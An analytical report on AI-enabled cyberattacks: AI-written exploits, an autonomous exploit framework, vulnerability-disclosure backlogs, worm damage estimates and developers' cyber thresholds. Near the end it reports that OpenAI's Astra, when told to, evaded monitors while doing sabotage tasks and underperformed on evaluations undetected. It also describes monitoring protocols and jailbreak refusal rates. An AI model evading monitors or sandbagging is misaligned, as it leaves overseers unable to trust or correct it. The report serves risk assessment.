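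The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the many serious, previously unknown flaws that AI found in Firefox, Chrome and Linux. It might still be true of the models available to attackers, because Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their strongest systems and defenders had them first. Attackers may also have had little reason to look for zero-days while so many organizations left n-days unpatched. In either case, the count of exploited zero-days would stay low and would be weak evidence of what the best models can do.

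Povolny's second explanation also deserves more weight than he gives it. Defenders can rediscover and patch only the flaws they look for, and RAND's records show that a skilled group could keep most of its flaws secret for years. If a spy agency used AI to build up a stock of exploits in the summer of 2026, few would be in Google's data by August.

### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

A single well-documented attack can settle some questions that totals can't. On May 11, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (confirming a login with something besides a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at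 once.

Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it didn't believe the model was its own Gemini. The script contained detailed help menus, long explanatory notes like those in teaching materials, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google also considered the type of flaw, a logic error that a language model is more likely to spot than a fuzzer. The tool's developer had coded in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the rest of the login rules.

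The notes and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the script. They are much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. The type of flaw doesn't show that a model found it either, since human reviewers also find logic errors. Google may have had other evidence that it didn't publish.

The exploit was also less powerful than the word "zero-day" may suggest, because it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. It bypassed two-factor authentication, which exists largely to make stolen passwords useless. Criminals can buy those passwords in bulk, so the exploit would still have been valuable for a mass campaign, though it was far less powerful than an exploit chain that takes over a fully updated phone.

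The exploit may never have worked in practice, because SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, the maker patched it, and Google thinks its intervention may have prevented the campaign. If nobody used the exploit before the patch, the flaw shouldn't be counted as an exploited zero-day, even though the exploit is one of the clearest signs of AI use on record.

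### How investigators attribute an attack to AI

The evidence of AI use in the May case depended on the criminals' carelessness. An attacker can remove the most obvious signs by deleting a script's comments or asking the model to write in a terse style. Someone could also imitate those signs. As more ordinary programmers use AI, investigators will learn less about an attack from finding signs of AI in the code, because a model may have written only a minor part, such as the menu.

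AI developers can also find evidence in their users' prompts. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known CVEs and check whether exploits for them worked. It also saw other groups tell the model to play a security expert so that it would help them look for flaws in routers. Prompts show directly what an attacker was trying to do, but they rarely show whether the result worked on a victim. Google also can't see the prompts that attackers send to another company's model or to one they run on their own machines.

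### The BeyondTrust flaw

AI's role is clearer in a case from the defenders' side. A research agent called Hacktron AI found a flaw, CVE-2026-1731, in BeyondTrust software that companies use to give staff remote access to other machines. The flaw let an attacker run commands on the server without logging in. It was high-value by the definition used here because it gave strong access to a product that many organizations trust with their most sensitive systems.

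Help Net Security reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit the vulnerability within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data, escalated their privileges and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners. Several unrelated groups could therefore have broken into the systems of a customer who waited a week to patch.

The case is evidence that AI can find a flaw attackers want. It does not show whether the attackers used AI, and they exploited the flaw as an n-day, after its disclosure. It also does not show that the discovery made things worse, because somebody else might have found the flaw later and used it while no fix existed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google treats confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

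TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that an August 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program for managing printers, began four days after the disclosure of two flaws and hit hundreds of organizations. In this case the attacker probably did use AI, to build and test exploits and to list targets. The first attacks on BeyondTrust came about as soon after disclosure, so the interval alone isn't a reliable sign of AI.

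### The November 2026 framework

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. In November, Google said it had now seen this happen. Its analysts had found a framework called exploit_agent on a server left open to the internet. The framework connected several language models, some from commercial providers and some running locally. It compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it, without a person approving each step.

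According to the published accounts, the framework worked on flaws that the software's makers had already found and fixed, although Google described this as automated "vulnerability discovery". NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that these are n-days and that the framework wasn't necessarily finding anything unknown. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said of the wider trend that attackers are mostly still going after known issues, only faster and on a larger scale.

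The framework is therefore strong evidence about automation but weak evidence about finding new flaws. It still bears indirectly on the tripwire, because an attacker who can automatically turn patches into exploits has most of the steps that follow discovery in place, and could add a model that finds new flaws without changing much else.

It isn't certain how well the framework worked. The server held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords, planting back doors and removing those of rival hackers. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said this was the first example Google had identified of an attacker automating everything from discovery to gaining access to organizations. But NDTV notes that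 Google doesn't link any particular exploit from the framework to the stolen data. The operator could have obtained some or all of that data with guessed passwords. A comment in a configuration file called the framework a "pilot", which suggests the operator was still trying it out.

Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its short announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, goes on to promote the company's own AI security products. Because the evidence is one server, this interest is a reason to treat the word "era" with some caution, though not to doubt that the server existed.

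OpenAI's agents provide a different kind of case, since they used an unknown flaw during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### From one case to a rate

One confirmed case disproves a claim that something never happens. After May 2026, nobody could reasonably claim that criminals had never used AI to prepare a zero-day exploit or, after November, that no attacker had let AI write and launch exploits unattended.

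The number of known cases is a poor guide to the total, because it also depends on how often attackers make mistakes. Google learned of the November framework from a server that its operator had failed to protect. One such discovery would suggest about two operators in all if half of them make that mistake, but about fifty if only one in fifty does. Google doesn't know which rate is closer to the truth, and the operators most capable of finding new flaws probably also make the fewest mistakes.

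## Expert estimates and arguments about damage

Neither trials nor attack records show how much damage would follow if an AI system crossed the tripwire. The case for expecting serious damage is an argument with five premises:

1. AI greatly increases the supply of high-value exploits.
2. Attackers obtain those exploits, or a system that can make them.
3. Defenders can't fix the flaws fast enough.
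4. Attackers are held back mainly by a lack of exploits, and not by the other steps of an attack.
5. Damage grows with the number of exploits.

If each of the five premises independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the premises are only partly true, the damage would be smaller but would still occur.

### The supply of valuable exploits

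VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI has added much of value. Seven months into Project Glasswing, VulnCheck could trace 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026, and knew of attacks on only two. Of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had reported, it had marked about 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419.

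These totals are a poor measure of the supply of high-value exploits because one exploit chain can be worth more than hundreds of minor flaws. The duplicates also aren't evidence that the model lacks skill.

Halstead and Righetti (2026) set a stricter standard in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They define an "elite exploit" as one that runs the attacker's code remotely, needs no action by the victim, gives at least an administrator's privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. They knew of no exploit by an AI system that met all four conditions. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit failed only the last condition, because few servers run FreeBSD. Anthropic's later Linux attack probably fails it too, since it needs an uncommon feature. The evidence for a larger supply is therefore good for high-value exploits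 in general, but weaker for exploits that could spread around the world by themselves.

### How attackers could obtain them

Developers have kept their strongest models from the general public, so most attackers have to use weaker ones. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier doubts that the gap between restricted and public models is large. He points out that the UK's AI Security Institute found the already generally available GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview. Some of Halstead and Righetti's survey respondents also worried that a skilled group could steal a model's weights, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits as a service.

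Attackers can also benefit from defenders' searches without having the defenders' model because, as Chauvin notes, a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. According to Halstead and Righetti, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview wrote exploits for 18 of 21 Windows kernel flaws disclosed over two months, the first within 31 minutes of the patch. An attacker with a model that good at exploitation could rely on defenders to find the flaws, and the damage would then depend on how quickly people install the patches.

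### Finding faster than fixing

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has disclosed. The September figures below are from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November figures are from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
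| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Fixes lag partly because maintainers are slow, but also because Anthropic had reported only about 13 percent of its findings to them by November. Poireault describes checking the findings as a bottleneck for Anthropic itself.

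The ledger also leaves out many repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws after its search with Mythos Preview, more than the 217 fixes the ledger lists for all software. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a newspaper editorial, puts Project Glasswing's verified vulnerabilities at more than 129,000 between April and July. Most of those must be missing from Anthropic's ledger, so its count of fixes is a minimum.

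OpenSSL is one example of the load on volunteers. *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an Infosecurity Magazine article by a writer from OpenSSL, reports that the project's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Of a little over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, 43 led to a CVE. Someone still had to study the others, and showing that a flaw can't be exploited is often harder than showing that it can.

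Some projects have responded by discouraging people from reporting flaws. Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward program for open-source flaws on October 1, 2026, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Curl's developers had already ended their rewards after receiving many poor reports, some entirely made up.

To see how a backlog builds up, suppose a small project has 200 hours a month for security work. Assessing a report takes four hours, one report in ten describes a real flaw, and fixing a flaw takes 20 hours. The average report therefore takes 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6 hours, and the team can handle about 33 a month.

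| Reports received a month | Hours to assess each | Reports handled a month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 70 | 4 | 33 | 440 |
| 70 | 1 | 67 | 40 |
| 140 | 1 | 67 | 880 |

With 70 reports a month and no help from AI, the backlog after a year includes about 44 real flaws, and a new report waits 13 months to be assessed. If AI cuts assessment to one hour per report, the team almost keeps up, but it falls behind again if the number of reports doubles. That time saving is realistic, since the Times Leader editorial mentions a Microsoft tool that verified suspected Linux flaws in about 22 minutes each, for $3.60.

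More accurate reports would make the backlog worse. If half the reports described real flaws, the average report would take 14 hours and the team could handle only 14 a month. The team can limit the danger by fixing the most serious flaws first, if it can recognize them before assessing everything else.

A patch protects only the machines that have it. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 suggesting that it took around 100 days for half of users to install a patch. Patching has since become faster, at least in emergencies. In 2021, while attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail software, owners patched 80 percent of servers within 10 days of the fix's release and more than 92 percent within 23 days. Ordinary patching is slower. The Times Leader editorial cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws known to be under attack,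 and says that many organizations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws.

The last few percent of machines to be patched matter a great deal for a worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In 2017 the worm WannaCry could in principle have infected about 400 million machines. If 8 percent of them had been unpatched, it would have had 32 million targets, more than a hundred times the roughly 230,000 machines it infected.

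Sometimes users can't install a fix that already exists. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses projects that fixed a flaw in their main code but not in a released version. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find, which presumably helps attackers as much as defenders.

### Sparse and dense discovery

Whether defenders ever catch up depends on how many flaws remain. Attackers gain when both sides have found few of a program's flaws (Chauvin calls this sparse discovery) and lose when both have found nearly all of them (dense discovery).

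A shortage of skilled labor has kept vulnerability discovery sparse. Fuzzers helped only a little because somebody has to set them up for each program. AI agents need far less preparation, so defenders can use them to search a lot of neglected code and, eventually, new code before it is released. A flaw fixed before release never exposes users, because it doesn't need a public patch.

Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. He thinks that most severe flaws are easy to spot for anyone who reads the right code with security in mind, and that nobody had read most of these programs that way. His exceptions include flaws that depend on the exact timing of events and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview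 did.

Firefox provides a rough check on Chauvin's guess. If the 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview were 70 to 80 percent of the total, between 68 and 116 remained, and the 81 that GPT-6 Cyber found later are within that range. But Mozilla rated all 81 as high severity, while the 271 probably included less severe flaws. Mythos Preview may therefore have missed a larger share of the severe flaws than Chauvin guessed, unless many of the 81 were in newer code.

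He still expects a difficult 2026 and 2027, because defenders are now finding flaws that have built up over years in software people already use, and those flaws need public patches. Many industrial and household devices rarely or never get updates, and some can't. Owners also have good reason to hesitate before updating, since an update can break a working system.

Chauvin thinks that AI's skill at writing exploits mostly favors attackers, who can use an exploit directly. Exploits also help defenders judge how severe a flaw is, so the many organizations with backlogs of tens of thousands of unpatched flaws can decide which to patch first, but they still have to do the patching. Chauvin believes attackers now exploit so few critical flaws mainly because they lack time, so faster exploit writing would lead to more attacks. Some of the unexploited flaws are surely in software that nobody wants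 to attack, so the rise may be smaller than he expects. He also thinks the attackers' advantage will fade as usable flaws run out.

Schneier thinks the world will become more dangerous in the short term, because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. In the long run, he expects AI to write much safer software and give defenders the advantage over attackers.

Halstead and Righetti think a better model would raise the risk for roughly two weeks to three months after its release, while users install patches. Defenders would plausibly start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as software tested with AI replaces older versions. With a stronger model every few months, though, one dangerous period could run into the next.

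The Times Leader editorial rejects much of the short-term alarm and treats the many discoveries as reason for guarded optimism. It argues that defenders have at least a temporary advantage, since there is little evidence that criminals have had widespread success with AI, and it cites the tiny share of disclosed flaws that attackers have exploited. That share is weak evidence because it falls whenever defenders disclose more flaws, even if the number of attacks stays the same. The editorial is more convincing about flaws that makers have found and users have patched, but its own figures on slow patching show how many organizations have yet to install the patches.

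### The other steps of an attack

Halstead and Righetti argue that the exploit is by far the hardest part of making a destructive worm. According to press reports, analysts at the US National Security Agency spent nearly a year finding the flaw behind an exploit called EternalBlue and writing the code to use it. The part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files now typically sells for about $1,000. A group known as the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue in April 2017, and within two months attackers had used it in both WannaCry and another worm, NotPetya. These are the only major worm attacks since 2009 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use.

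But although everyone had access to the leaked exploits, state hackers from North Korea and Russia built the two worms. Lone hackers far outnumber state hackers, and some would have been willing to release a destructive worm, so the rest of the work of building one was probably too hard for them to finish before most owners had patched. Even the state group that wrote WannaCry made numerous errors in its code. However, a model that writes good exploits would probably also help with the rest of a worm, because both are programming tasks.

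Attacks on a chosen organization involve many more steps. The UK's AI Security Institute tests these skills with a simulated 32-step network attack. Over that many steps, a small difference in the success rate at each step makes a large difference in how many attacks succeed. An agent with one try at each step and a 90 percent chance of success on each would finish about 3 percent of its attacks. At 97 percent it would finish 38 percent, and at 99 percent, 72 percent. Agents can often retry a failed step, which improves their odds, but on a real network each failure may alert the staff.

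Two real cases suggest that these steps are becoming less of an obstacle. One is the attack on Hugging Face described earlier. The other is a spying campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that Anthropic detected in September 2025. AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tactical work against about 30 organizations.

If AI carries out the whole attack, exploits are no longer the only thing holding attackers back, but the expected damage rises. Chauvin worries most about small organizations and individuals with weak defenses, who have been fairly safe because skilled criminals had better uses for their time. He thinks AI intrusions could multiply the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people by ten or more. Much of this harm wouldn't require new high-value exploits, so safeguards triggered by this tripwire might do little to prevent it.

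### From NotPetya to tens of billions a year

Karnofsky reaches his figure of tens of billions of dollars a year by starting from NotPetya's $10 billion in damage and assuming that exploits like those behind it become far more common and that defenders can't compensate. He acknowledges that many years have no attack on this scale and that damage from significant cyberattacks seems to be falling.

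The $10 billion figure is uncertain. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate with a published method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). It adds $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies to a $7.3 billion drop in revenue along their supply chains, for a total of $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. That total excludes governments and Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti's adjustment for these omissions raises it to about $17 billion. The estimate may also be too high, because competitors may have picked up some of the lost sales. A cruder calculation from a Ukrainian minister's figures gives about $2.6 billion.

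Tens of billions of dollars a year in damage would be a very large increase. Between 2009 and 2025, only one worm cost about $10 billion. Damage of $20 billion a year would require two such worms every year, about 34 times the historical rate. One $100 billion attack every five years would also average $20 billion a year.

Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have cost about $100 billion. WannaCry spread for seven hours, with infections doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, before a researcher activated a "kill switch" in its code. Six more hours at that pace would have brought 8 million infections and $66 billion in damage, assuming that each infection cost the same and no machine was patched. The same calculation gives $2.2 trillion for 12 more hours instead of six, which is hard to believe because growth slows as a worm runs out of new victims. Halstead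 and Righetti call this method simple and unreliable.

NotPetya is also an imperfect example of an attack using unknown vulnerabilities. Microsoft had patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploited months earlier, so the worm used an n-day. It entered Ukraine through accounting software that most of the country's companies used. It could also reach patched machines using Mimikatz, a freely available tool that collects passwords from a computer's memory. Karnofsky counts Mimikatz as one of NotPetya's two main exploits, but defenders already knew about it. An elite exploit for an unpatched flaw could do more harm than NotPetya did, but part of NotPetya's cost came from methods that a better supply of exploits wouldn't change.

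Damage also needn't rise in proportion to the number of exploits. A few very large attacks probably account for most of the harm from worms, and a big attack pushes owners to improve their security, which is why major worms became rarer after 2005. The spread of skills to more people may matter more than an increase in exploits. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, so a shortage of willing attackers is unlikely to prevent similar attacks.

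### The GovAI survey

Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate this risk in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, a mix of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", who had scored highly in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round in December and January, after Anthropic reported the spying campaign.

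Respondents considered a world without further progress in AI and one in which a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work each. They were to assume by default that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

The study's risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, it multiplies the chance that the class can launch a destructive worm within a year by the chance that at least one member is willing to. If the result is pᵢ and a major attack costs D, the expected damage from the first one that year is

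[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × D

An example with two classes of attacker and invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose lone hackers have a 1 percent chance of being able to attack and an 80 percent chance of being willing, so p is 0.8 percent. States have a 90 percent chance of being able and a 5 percent chance of being willing, so p is 4.5 percent. The chance of an attack is then about 5.3 percent, and if an attack does $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $0.5 billion. If AI raises the hackers' chance of being able to attack to 25 percent and leaves the states' chance unchanged, the chance of an attack rises to about 24 percent and the expected damage rises more than fourfold, to $2.4 billion.

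The model treats everyone in a class as equally capable. This probably understates the risk from lone hackers, because respondents estimated that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. If a quarter of 10,000 hackers could write an elite exploit, that would be 2,500 people, and an attack would require only one of them. Halstead and Righetti say that, in hindsight, a separate figure for the size of each class might have been better.

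The model's estimate of the added damage from the first major worm, given this kind of AI, is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Survey respondents also gave direct estimates. The first two baseline figures in the table were calculated from the increases they reported.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With elite exploits from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | About 12% | 41% |
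| Superforecasters: the same chance | About 5% | 15% |
| Experts: expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters: the same damage | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti find the baselines in the last two rows implausible, although those rows seem to support Karnofsky's estimate of tens of billions of dollars a year. Past worms cost on the order of $1 billion a year, about a tenth of those baselines. The relative increases are more credible. Multiplying $1 billion by three to five would add $2 billion to $4 billion a year, which agrees with the risk model.

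The estimates better fit Karnofsky's other standard, which is a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion. A 15 to 41 percent chance in one year would surely qualify. But those chances apply only if the model is freely available and gives lone hackers abilities that even many states may lack. An AI system could make expert researchers five times as fast, and so arguably cross the tripwire, without giving lone hackers those abilities.

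Halstead and Righetti warn that their sample was small, that they recruited experts who were easy to reach, and that readers should treat the figures as order-of-magnitude guides. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level groups are. They had read a 16-page early version of the study that left out its probability estimates, and reading it may have made them more likely to see exploits as the main obstacle. Halstead and Righetti themselves supplied the cost of each attack in the risk model. They thank Karnofsky, among others, for reviews, discussions or comments, so the study isn't a fully independent check on his reasoning.

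Forecasts like the survey's can go out of date quickly. The median expert expected AI to give lone hackers this ability in 2031 or 2032 (the study gives both years), and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030. They answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative and say it is hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview, without safeguards, would already give lone hackers this ability.

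## How developers have defined and applied the threshold

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how much damage it could do. Most of the largest developers have published frameworks that name the cyber capabilities at which they would add safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI applied the highest level of its framework to a model for the first time.

### The published thresholds

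OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do this by running entire attacks on fairly well-defended targets automatically, or by finding "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities and exploiting them automatically.

A model reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wants these levels to catch risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That damage figure is well above the $10 billion and $100 billion that Karnofsky used.

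The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, has collected its members' thresholds. The table compares the most relevant ones, as the Forum listed them in May 2026, with Karnofsky's tripwire and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Threshold | Discovery or exploitation | Novelty | Value of targets | Human involvement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tripwire | Either | New flaws, exploits or combinations | High-value | Any amount | Dramatic acceleration |
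| OpenAI, High | Both | Not required | "Operationally relevant" flaws | Automated | Fewer bottlenecks, no figure |
| OpenAI, Critical | Both | Zero-day exploits | Many hardened, critical systems | None | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Neither named | Not mentioned | High-impact attacks | AI helps people | Not mentioned |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Both | Critical zero-days | Popular, well-secured software | Automated | Before defenders can find and patch |
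| Anthropic, cyber operations | Discovery, as an example | Novel exploit chains, as an example | Sophisticated, destructive attacks | AI helps people or acts alone | "Significantly enhance", no figure |
| Amazon | Both | New flaws | High-value flaws | Moderately skilled person | Not mentioned |
| EU code of practice | Both, as examples | Not required | Critical systems, as an example | Not specified | Not mentioned |

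Amazon's wording is the closest to Karnofsky's on novelty and value, but it concerns people with moderate skill. Meta's is the only one that involves a race, but the race is between AI and defenders, whereas the acceleration factor compares researchers with and without AI. A model could make researchers five times as fast and still not meet Meta's threshold, because defenders with the same model might patch the flaws in time.

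Google DeepMind defines its level by the harm that would follow. To apply it, an evaluator has to estimate the damage, which involves the same uncertainty that affected the GovAI survey.

Anthropic's wording comes from the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but required no safeguards for that capability, so it wasn't a formal threshold. The EU code, published in July 2025, has no cyber threshold either. Developers who sign it must assess the risk of cyber offence, and they set their own risk levels.

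According to the Forum, most frameworks combine two ideas: AI that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out whole attacks alone. It adds that the frameworks generally don't discuss what highly skilled, well-resourced attackers could do with AI. Karnofsky's tripwire is mainly about these attackers, since it concerns work beyond the human state of the art.

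### Autonomy without speed, and speed without autonomy

OpenAI's Critical level depends on what a model can do alone, while Karnofsky's tripwire depends on how much it speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities. A system could meet one threshold without meeting the other.

A hypothetical system called Hermit can find unknown flaws in a browser, a phone or a server program and build a complete exploit chain with no human help. Each chain takes eight months and costs $2 million because Hermit needs so much computing power, and a skilled human team could build a comparable chain in the same time for the same money. Hermit would meet the Critical level, but its acceleration factor would be one, because a team that spent its budget on Hermit would find no more flaws than before.

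A hypothetical system called Partner loses its way unless a researcher corrects it every few minutes, but with that help it is very good at recognizing dead ends. A team that used to make two high-value findings a year makes twelve with Partner, on the same budget. This sixfold speedup would cross the tripwire on most readings of "dramatically", but Partner would fall short of Critical because it can't finish anything alone.

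Partner might also fall short of High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, objects that AI could massively boost human hackers before it automates their work, and describes the Critical level as extremely high. OpenAI could still rate Partner as High, because the framework gives the two kinds of automation only as examples of removing a bottleneck, but the wording doesn't require that rating.

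Anyone with enough money could use Hermit to do harm, whereas Partner would mostly help a state program or another group that already employs experts.

Systems like either of them may be rare, because an agent that can work alone can usually also run cheaply in many copies. The Linux exploits cost OpenAI about $1,280 each, far less than Hermit's price. The gap matters most for a model that arrives shortly before full autonomy, when a framework based on automation might not yet require anything.

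The threshold also affects what developers test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's own experts supervised Astra as it searched for vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system. They watched for safety problems and checked the results, but weren't allowed to share ideas or influence the direction of the research. OpenAI acknowledges that in most AI-assisted vulnerability research, a person steers the agent away from dead ends. Keeping the experts from helping suits a test of autonomy, but the test didn't measure how fast a researcher would be with Astra or compare that with researchers working without it.

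### From "cannot rule out" to release

In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. It later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating, explaining that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself.

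On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI had already stopped other work because of the attack on Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run and many Astra workloads were still on hold at the time of publication. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new requirements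 in place.

Meanwhile the company gathered evidence on Astra. In a supervised search of a browser for vulnerabilities, Astra used a main agent with up to 64 agents under it and produced a working exploit chain after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to that release. It produced a working exploit against the operating system within 12 hours.

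On September 1 OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to get that rating, and in the same announcement judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. The release began 27 days after the first warning, on September 3. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced security tasks such as writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw. A small group of testers got access for advanced work, and approved defenders were to get it later.

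OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 and rated it Critical as well. This time it offered the model only to selected customers in its program for security professionals.

The evidence for Astra's rating is strong on exploitation and autonomy but limited in breadth. The Critical level refers to "many" hardened, critical systems, but the supervised tests covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's framework allows for this by basing decisions on "holistic judgment" as well as scores. The system card gives biology test scores that would suggest a model had reached a threshold, such as 31 percent on a set of virology questions, but gives none for its cyber tests. An outsider therefore can't tell what result would have kept Astra at High.

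### The safeguards that followed

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never announced a complete halt. For 25 days it said Astra might be Critical and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It designated the model Critical once it was satisfied with its safeguards.

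The instruction to halt may never take effect if a developer can wait for its safeguards before making a rating official. OpenAI can reply that it had specified much stronger safeguards by then, and that the framework already required extra protection for models forecast to become Critical. Karnofsky's rule for limit evals is stricter about when a developer must act, because a developer that can't rule out the capability has to act as though the model has it.

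Some of the new protections were responses to the Hugging Face attack and would probably have come anyway. The designation, or the suspicion that led to it, added these:

- OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened control over who could use them.
- It monitored all use of Astra with tools. For other models of Sol's ability or above, it required this only in reinforcement learning and evaluations.
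- A new Astra model had to pass alignment tests (checks that it stays within its instructions) before staff could use it, and then went through a period of restricted use.
- For the public release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and added monitors that can stop an agent's unauthorized actions.

The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour is short compared with the 12 hours or more that Astra took to build its exploits, but it is plenty of time to use a finished one.

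On prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. An attacker can try more than once, however. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed against Astra 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59), and against Sol more than 99 percent of the time. These figures are for the model alone. In the public version, separate classifiers also screen requests, and repeated attempts may get an account flagged.

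OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being caught. It could also deliberately do badly on evaluations undetected. This doesn't undermine Astra's rating, since it is already at the highest level, but it would make a low score from a similar model less reassuring.

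### Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing, with no formal cyber threshold to compel it.

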